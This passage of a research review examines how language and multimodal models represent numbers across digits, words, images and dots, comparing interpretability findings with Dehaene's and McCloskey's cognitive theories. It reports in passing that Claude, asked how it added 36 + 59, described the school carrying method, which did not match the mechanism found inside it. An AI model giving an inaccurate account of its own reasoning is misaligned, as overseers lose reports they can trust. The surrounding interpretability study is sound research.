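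$$\alpha\, r_T\left(\sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\; \cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

where $r_T$ is the original distance from the circle's centre and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For "four months after March", steering from 7 to 6 should change July to June.

On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer in every task, although the researchers had never fitted the probes on calendar questions. But they had to set $\alpha$ to 10, which pushes the vectors far beyond their normal range. Success also varied between prompts, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". Later layers evidently use these features, but probably also use other information about the total.

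To find the neurons that do the adding, the researchers measured how much of each layer-18 neuron's output lies in the answer subspace. They chose a threshold by eye, and 28 neurons met it for digit sums. All the neurons that met it for the calendar tasks were among those 28, except one in the hours task. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, with these neurons switched off and with every other neuron in that layer's MLP switched off. The calendar questions stay within one cycle, such as 12 months.

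| Task | Normal | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |
| Sums in digits | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |

Each neuron responds at regular intervals and writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22, so the neurons with periods 5, 10 and 20 each point to 2 on their circle, while those with period 2 point to "even". When the researchers switched off only the two neurons that handle odd and even totals, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

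Each question in the hours task gives the starting time in digits and the amount to add as a word. The same neurons combine the two, but "four" and 18 do not necessarily have a common code before that point. Each neuron in this type of MLP reads the stream through two sets of weights and multiplies the results. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one set mainly reads the starting time and the other mainly reads the amount. The word and the digits could therefore lie along different directions until the neuron combines them.

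The separation might also reflect the numbers' roles rather than their format, since the starting time was always in digits and the amount always in words. Reversing the formats, as in "4 hours after eighteen o'clock", would settle this. For now, the study gives clearer evidence of a common representation for the total than for the inputs. De Varda and colleagues analysed the same model and found that digits and English shared, on average, a quarter of the circuit. It would also help to know whether these 28 neurons belong to that quarter.

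### English words within digit arithmetic

Wu and colleagues compared "5+3" with "five plus three" in Llama 3 and interpret their results through what they call the semantic hub hypothesis. They propose that early layers convert different kinds of input into a common space, middle layers work in that space, and late layers convert the result into the required form. They also propose that English, which dominates the training text, provides the framework for the space.

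They compared each of 1,123 sums and products in digits with every one of the English versions. The extra similarity they found between expressions of equal value may come from the sizes of the numbers in the question, rather than from both formats leading to a common result. The second number in each expression was always a single digit, so two sums with the same total have first numbers no more than 8 apart, while sums with different totals can start with numbers as far apart as 3 and 90. Comparing sums with close totals, such as 52 and 53, would be a better control than comparing totals chosen at random.

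The results for numbers that the model is about to write are more informative. In a PCA plot for 100 prompts such as "8=5+", the vector at the last token passed through the region of the English number words before it reached the digits. In the logit lens, though, the near tie between "three" and 3 mentioned earlier lasted until around layer 25. English therefore seems to dominate much less in arithmetic than when the model processed Chinese text, where the English word was clearly ahead of the Chinese one from layer 17 to layer 31.

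A vector that represents the number 3 without a format should produce a tie, provided that both tokens are well above chance at those layers. The model would then shift to the digit around layer 25. This roughly agrees with Feucht and colleagues' finding that the circle of months appears at layers 22 to 25 in a closely related model with the same number of layers.

Wu and colleagues also intervened in the common space. They report that steering with English had the corresponding effects on other kinds of input, including, in one example, an arithmetic expression. This is better evidence than similarity that later layers use the common space, but an example can't show how reliably such steering works across numbers.

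A broader study found a similar pattern across layers. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) tested five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters on 18 kinds of reasoning, including arithmetic, written as prose, mathematical notation and code. Neurons that responded about equally to all three forms were most common in the middle layers, while neurons specific to one form dominated the early and late layers.

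Yuan and Su's causal evidence is weaker than it looks. They replaced 10 directions of a vector with values from the same problem in another form. This preserved 90 to 96% of the model's output, but a replacement that had no effect would preserve 100%. Even in the middle layers, the vectors grouped more strongly by form than by type of problem. The study also didn't compare number words with digits.

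### An estimate and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described a different way of adding in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute network made of interpretable features and traced which features contributed to each answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths that together give 95. One adds rough values, such as "around 40" and "around 60", to reach about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 promotes answers that end in 5.

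A rough total is enough here because only one number ending in 5 lies within 5 of 92. The method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. With a larger error, the last digit would still be right but the answer would be off by 10 or more, such as 85 or 105. Levy and Geva found many mistakes of this kind in Llama 3 8B, though they used longer sums and a different model.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also responded when Claude worked out years in citations and filled in spreadsheet values, so it doesn't depend on a plus sign. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method schools teach, adding the units and carrying the 1.

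### How well the paths match Dehaene's codes

Claude's rough path may correspond to the magnitude code, since it treats nearby quantities alike. Its last-digit path resembles a memorised fact, so it may correspond to the verbal code, where Dehaene places memorised arithmetic.

But the comparison has several problems. Dehaene treats recall and magnitude as alternative ways to solve a small addition, whereas neither of Claude's paths can produce 95 alone. People also recite the whole sum, "six plus nine is fifteen", while Claude's path gives only the last digit. In the triple-code model, tasks that depend on the last digit, such as telling odd from even, use the visual code, so if Claude's last-digit path has a counterpart among the three codes, the visual code is at least as good a candidate as the verbal one.

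To count as a magnitude code, the rough path would also have to respond to "thirty-six" as it does to 36, and the model would have to use it to decide which of two numbers is larger. The example of 36 + 59 does not test either requirement.

In Llama, one family of features may do both jobs. The circle with period 100 gives a rough estimate of a number's size, and the circles with smaller periods make the estimate more precise. Without the two neurons for odd and even totals, the model's answers shifted towards neighbouring numbers, much as one would expect if only the rough estimate remained. But because circles repeat, they are awkward for deciding which number is larger. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) raises this problem and proposes that models have a separate linear component for magnitude.

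The best match for a magnitude code may come from a task without arithmetic. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length, with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence". Three attention heads in layer 18 tracked how much of the sentence remained, and their output grew smoothly as the end approached.

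The vectors that these heads use to look up the target length lie along a curve, with similar lengths close together. A target given as a numeral also had a similar representation to one the model had inferred from the lengths of earlier strings. This is what we would expect from a code for quantity, but Dunefsky and colleagues compared these representations by similarity and gave the explicit targets as numerals, not words.

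The semantic hub isn't a magnitude code either. Wu and colleagues took the idea of the hub from a theory that places a general store of meaning in the anterior temporal lobe, whereas Dehaene places magnitude in the parietal lobe. Brain damage can impair general meaning but spare magnitude. Jefferies and colleagues described a patient who could still compare digits and clouds of dots despite having semantic dementia, which damages the anterior temporal lobe.

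### Back to "seven" or 7

Once a model has a common number, it still has to write that number in some format. When Feucht and colleagues moved a total from one prompt to another, the model wrote it in the receiving prompt's format, which suggests that the required format is represented outside the directions that hold the number. They didn't analyse how the model then turns 14 into "February".

This conversion can fail on its own, as it did for "twenty months after October". A similar failure may explain some of the wrong answers to sums written in words.

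Gould and colleagues combined the place of a Roman numeral with the sequence of "one" and passed the result through the successor head, which should then have promoted the next number word. It didn't do so for any of the twelve numerals. For nine of them, it promoted the right number in another format, such as "Third" instead of "three" for II, "eighth" instead of "eight" for VII, and 13 instead of "thirteen" for XII. The other three were I, V and X, which the model again treated as letters. Gould and colleagues suspect that their maps didn't separate number from format perfectly, so the errors may be partly a product of the method.

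Llama gets from "six months after August" to "February" through an internal number, so it isn't using Dehaene's asemantic route, which links names directly. His semantic route doesn't fit either, because it uses approximate magnitude and Llama's number is exact, at least up to the hundreds. McCloskey's theory fits better because it places an exact abstract code between separate stages of comprehension and production. However, this is evidence about calculation, and the theories disagree most about transcoding.

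None of these studies asked a model simply to rewrite "forty-seven" as 47. Gould and colleagues came closest when they converted VII into "seven" by keeping the number part of the vector and replacing the format part. Like Dehaene's asemantic route, this required no estimate of size. But they made the conversion themselves with maps they had fitted, and a model asked to do it might work differently.

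Distributed alignment search could test this with format as the variable. It would use pairs of prompts, one asking for a number in digits and the other in words, to look for directions that change 47 into "forty-seven" without changing its value. If it found such directions, the first layer where they work would show when the model sets the format. Swapping the number and the format separately could then show whether the model handles rewriting the same way it handles the answer to a sum.

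## Numbers read from images, and quantities without symbols

A multimodal model can receive the same sum as typed text or as a picture. It turns patches of the picture into vectors and puts them into the same residual stream as the vectors for text tokens. A researcher can therefore check whether the model represents an answer such as 52 along the same directions in both cases. Juan and colleagues did this in October 2026, in *Beyond the Readout*, using distributed alignment search, the method Feucht and colleagues had used on Llama.

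### The same sum, typed and pictured

The model was Gemma4-12B-it, an open model from Google with 48 layers. It added and subtracted whole numbers, with answers from 0 to 99. Each problem had a text version, written in the prompt as in "17 + 35 =", and an image version, shown only in a picture with black characters on a white background. The researchers kept only the problems that the model answered correctly in both versions.

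The four conditions were text addition, text subtraction, image addition and image subtraction. Each had its own search at layer 43 for a subspace of 22 directions in which swapping the state between two runs would also swap the answer. The searches used the last token before the answer, the only position with the same role in text and images. When the state was swapped within the resulting subspaces, the model wrote the complete expected answer 69 to 86% of the time.

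Juan and colleagues then reused each subspace in the other conditions. To try a text subspace on images, they took two image sums and swapped only the part of the state that lay in the text subspace. Raw success rates would be misleading here, because swaps work less well in images even with a subspace learned on images. They therefore measured recovery:

$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{reused}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

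Each $S$ is the share of swaps that produce the complete expected answer. $S_{\text{own}}$ uses the subspace learned on the condition under test, and $S_{\text{random}}$ uses a random subspace of the same size. Suppose that, on images, swaps succeed 75% of the time with the image subspace, 40% with the text subspace and 1% with a random one. Recovery is then $(40 - 1)/(75 - 1) = 39/74$, or about 53%.

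That is close to the real average recovery of 53.2% when the format changed between text and images but the operation stayed the same. Recovery was higher, averaging 77.3%, when the operation changed but the format did not. So the format of the sum affected the directions more than the operation did.

### What a rotation recovers

If the two formats share a geometry, it should be possible to turn a change of answer in one into the matching change in the other. Juan and colleagues measured how the 22 coordinates change when the answer to a text sum changes, and fitted a map to the corresponding change in images:

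$$\Delta z_{\text{image}} \approx \alpha\, Q\, \Delta z_{\text{text}}$$

Here $Q$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and $\alpha$ is a single number that scales every direction equally. They added the converted change to the state of an image sum, and did the same from images to text. The table gives percent recovery on sums they had not used to fit the map.

| From, to | Reused unchanged | Rotated | Rotated and rescaled |
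|---|---|---|---|
| Text to images, addition | 30.3 | 53.1 | 79.1 |
| Text to images, subtraction | 53.4 | 81.1 | 98.3 |
| Images to text, addition | 59.9 | 70.4 | 95.0 |
| Images to text, subtraction | 69.2 | 82.8 | 93.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 71.8 | 91.4 |

A rotation with uniform rescaling can't change the relative distances between numbers. If it carries over nearly all the control, the numbers must have almost the same arrangement in both formats. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch some directions more than others, raised the average only to 96.3%. Random rotations recovered at most about 1%, so the particular rotation matters.

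Another control, rescaling without rotating, recovered only 0.6%, but this result is less informative than it looks. The order of the axes within each learned subspace is arbitrary, so matching the first text axis to the first image axis would fail even if the two subspaces were identical. The columns of the table also differ in more than the rotation, because the rotated changes are applied through the subspace learned on images, while direct reuse applies them through the one learned on text.

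Still, direct reuse lost about half of the effect, and the fitted map restored most of it. This is shared geometry along different directions, one of the four possible findings for a transformer. The directions partly overlap, though, because direct reuse would have recovered nothing if they were a quarter turn apart, as digits and words were in the toy example. A single search over text and images together might also find a subspace that works for both, much as the joint probe did in that example, but Juan and colleagues report no such search.

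The fitted scale was about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 in the other direction. These aren't reciprocals, because a least-squares fit shrinks the scale whenever the match is imperfect. Together, the two values imply that a change of answer moves the state about 0.7 times as far in images as in text.

The maps can also be chained. Some changes, such as going from text addition to image subtraction, involve both the format and the operation. For these, directly fitted maps recovered 80.7% on average, and chains of two simpler maps recovered 79.9%. Such close agreement would be surprising if each map had fit separately by chance.

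### The digit being written and the number held for later

The match might still come from the shared answer, because when a typed sum and a pictured sum both equal 52, the model is about to write a 5 in both cases.

Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, choosing each digit in its final step by comparing the residual stream with a stored vector for each of the ten digits. The differences among those ten vectors span nine dimensions. Juan and colleagues therefore split each 22-dimensional subspace into nine directions that contain all of its overlap with these differences and thirteen that have none. When they removed those nine directions, swaps produced the right answer less than 1% of the time in every condition. Removing nine random dimensions instead left success rates of 34 to 79%.

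The thirteen remaining directions still carried the number. Maps between conditions, fitted on 80 of the possible answers and tested on the other 20, picked the correct one of the 20 in 75.5% of cases, against 5% by chance. Random sets of thirteen directions that did not overlap with the digit differences reached 38.3%. Information about the number is therefore spread widely through the stream, but the learned directions hold more of it.

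To find out what the thirteen directions do, Juan and colleagues replaced two parts of one state with parts from runs on two other sums. In a run on 17 + 14, for example, which should print 31, they replaced the nine-direction part with the one from a sum that equals 52, and the thirteen-direction part with the one from a sum that equals 57. Both of those answers start with 5.

| Source of the nine directions | Source of the thirteen | Result |
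|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of trials |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2%, 52 in 3.7% |
| 52 | an unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% |

The probability of the 5 barely changed (0.963 when the sources matched, 0.965 when they didn't). In separate trials, the researchers supplied the shared first digit, and in 77.6% of cases the model's next choice was the last digit of the number in the thirteen directions. The edit persists because attention can read stored results from the earlier position. At layer 45 of the next step, the edit's effect begins to point towards the new digit.

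Similar outputs alone can't explain this. Answers of 52 and 57 both begin with 5, so a state that held only the next digit couldn't distinguish them. The thirteen directions do distinguish them, and the information they hold affects the rest of the answer.

The thirteen directions might hold only the next digit. When the two sources were numbers like 52 and 67, the model wrote the hybrid 57 in 51.6% of trials, so the directions do seem to supply the units. But if the 20 test answers were a random draw, the last digit alone would identify the right one about 45% of the time, well below 75.5%. The directions therefore seem to carry some information about the tens as well.

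In either case, the evidence concerns a number that the model is about to write. The same arrangement appeared when the prompt only asked Gemma to repeat a number such as 43. This suggests a store used for more than arithmetic, but nobody has shown that Gemma uses it to tell which of two numbers is larger.

### How far the Gemma result reaches

Both formats in this experiment are Arabic digits. Dehaene would assign a typed 7 and a pictured 7 to the same visual code, so the result doesn't show whether two of his codes converge. Juan and colleagues didn't test number words. Their measurements also come from one late layer, at a position where the answer is nearly computed, and they don't show how the model represents the 17 in "17 + 35" when it first reads that number.

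The result isn't clearly about magnitude either. The researchers used text addition to fit a rotation that maps each number to the next, then applied it to all four conditions. For numbers left out of the fit, the rotation's output was nearest the correct successor in 65 to 70% of cases, but accuracy fell when the rotation was repeated. This shows some regular order among neighbouring numbers, which an exact code could also have.

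The directions in Gemma may also be organised differently from those in Llama. In Llama-3.1-8B, the eleven learned directions closest to Fourier features accounted for about 84% of the effect on the answer, while the corresponding eleven in Gemma accounted for about 23%. A finding about how one model represents numbers therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others.

In a replication with Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, full swaps were much less effective, succeeding 30 to 40% of the time. After the split, the directions that held the number for later changed the next digit in 38.9% of trials, as often as a swap from a single source produced that source's next digit. The division of labour therefore also appeared in this model, though control was weaker overall. The replication didn't repeat the tests of direct reuse and rotation on the model's answers, so the figures of 53.2% and 91.4% come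 from Gemma alone.

### Different parts for text and images

Representations can have matching geometry even when different heads and neurons compute them. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for text and image versions of five tasks. These included sums such as "56 + 14", given as text or as a picture, and counting objects in a picture or words in a list. For each version, they found the smallest set of components that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer.

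On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlap was close to zero in the part of the prompt containing the sum or picture, 12% in the question, and 38% at the last token, where the model prepared the answer. These figures are corrected for chance and cover all five tasks, so they aren't specific to arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged parts of the circuits. Performance barely suffered when they used the text circuit's components for reading the question or producing the answer in an image task, or the reverse. Exchanging the components that process the sum or the picture reduced performance to the level obtained with random components. These exchanges changed which components stayed active but didn't move a number from one run to another. They show that different components can do the same job, but not that they pass the same vectors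 to one another.

In these models, the vectors for a picture resemble those for the matching text only in later layers. By then the model has already copied much of the information to later positions. Nikankin and colleagues copied the late picture vectors back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with text. Trying many pairs of layers and keeping the best probably inflated this figure. But doing the same with text vectors helped less in about 79% of cases, so the extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain.

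This fits the Gemma 4 result fairly well. Representations of text and images are most similar late in the model, at the last token, which is where Juan and colleagues looked. The same experiment at the operands, halfway through the network, might show much less similarity.

Models can get arithmetic on pictured numbers wrong even when they read the numbers correctly. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same multiplications as numerals, number words, images and audio. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, even where their accuracy on the multiplications fell substantially. Accuracy at reading numbers also differed from accuracy at calculating with them for unfamiliar numeral scripts.

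### From two to three in dots, fingers and digits

Because Dehaene's magnitude code doesn't depend on symbols, pictures of dots test for it more directly than pictures of digits do.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors, on pictures of dots, raised fingers, rendered spheres and handwritten digits. Within each format, they paired pictures showing two with similar pictures showing three, subtracted the vector for two from the vector for three, and averaged the differences to get a direction for "one more". They then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the differences in another format.

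Within a format, the direction was detectable in every model. Across formats, it beat a random baseline in 46.9% of cases. The results for one encoder, a SigLIP model trained to match pictures with captions, were among the best:

| Direction learned on | Dots | Fingers | Digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Fingers | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Digits | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
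| Spheres | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Dots and spheres agree best, but three objects usually cover more of a picture than two, so a direction for the area covered would produce the same agreement. The lower figures for digits are more interesting, since a handwritten 3 doesn't contain one more object than a 2. In the two encoders shown that were trained on pictures without captions or labels, digits shared no detectable direction with any kind of object.

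A likely reason is that captions use the same word for three dots and a 3, which would tend to make the encoder represent them similarly. Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause, and the models differ in other ways. They also tested only the step from two to three, which can't show whether the numbers lie in order along a line, as a magnitude code would require.

### Comparing quantities without naming them

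In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch so that they could control what it learned. In training, it counted characters in text up to 99, but black stones in pictures of a Go board only up to 49. When shown 50 to 99 stones, it never gave the right number. It printed 49, a small number such as 5, or nothing.

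They also trained it to judge whether a board and a list of characters contained equal quantities, again with no more than 49 stones. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for boards with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%. It could compare quantities that it couldn't name, much like the patient with semantic dementia. The model's result is less striking, because its training never linked those boards with their names.

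Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate, unconnected magnitudes for pictures and text. Part of their evidence is that the attention heads needed for counting stones and for counting characters didn't overlap at all in 73.58% of cases. But they found these heads by removing heads one at a time until accuracy dropped, and removing them in a different order might have left a different set. They report no comparison of the heads found by two such searches on the same task.

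The comparison task suggests the opposite. To match 75 stones with 75 characters, the model must represent both quantities in some comparable form. It may have a rough common scale and lack only the step from that scale to the number's name. Testing it on mismatched pairs, some differing by one stone and others by thirty, would show how fine this scale is.

Their evidence that the quantity survives inside the model is also weaker than it sounds. The probe checks each point on the board for a black stone, and the researchers add up the results, so its success shows that the model detects the stones, not that it represents their total. The probe succeeded with up to 120 stones, and a version of it worked in most layers of Qwen3-VL-32B, a full-sized model.

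Patching gives better evidence that information about a count moves out of the image positions. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots. Before layer 15, replacing one picture's vectors with the other's changed the answer. The information moved to the text positions between layers 15 and 22, and the correct number was among the ten most likely tokens from about layer 19 to layer 26. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), the main difference between stronger and weaker models also appeared after the picture had reached the language layers. In the stronger models, probes could still read the number of dots close to the output.

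These results show how the model converts dots to digits, but they don't show whether it passes through a state that "seven" and 7 also produce. To test this, a researcher would have to take the model's state after layer 22 for a picture of seven dots, substitute it for the state of the 4 in "4 + 2", and see whether the model answers 9. The experiment should also include a comparison task to test whether the state represents approximate size.

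### From a number word to a quantity

Models that draw pictures from text have to turn a number word into a quantity of objects. *DifFRACT* (2026) examines the features in one such model, which has separate streams of vectors for text and images. The prompt "five apples" activated features for neighbouring numbers as well as for five. In the image stream, one feature became more active as the number of objects increased.

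The experiment then amplified the text features for a single number in prompts that asked for five objects. Amplifying larger numbers produced more objects, but the counts did not match the amplified number. The pictures contained about five and a half objects on average with the features for "four" amplified, and more than six with those for "five".

This looks more like a magnitude code than anything found in the arithmetic experiments. Neighbouring numbers overlap, and a number word changes how much appears without fixing an exact count. However, strong amplification can distort a model, so the averages may not reflect how it normally represents "four" or "five". The tests used only number words, and the digit 5 might activate a sharper set of features.
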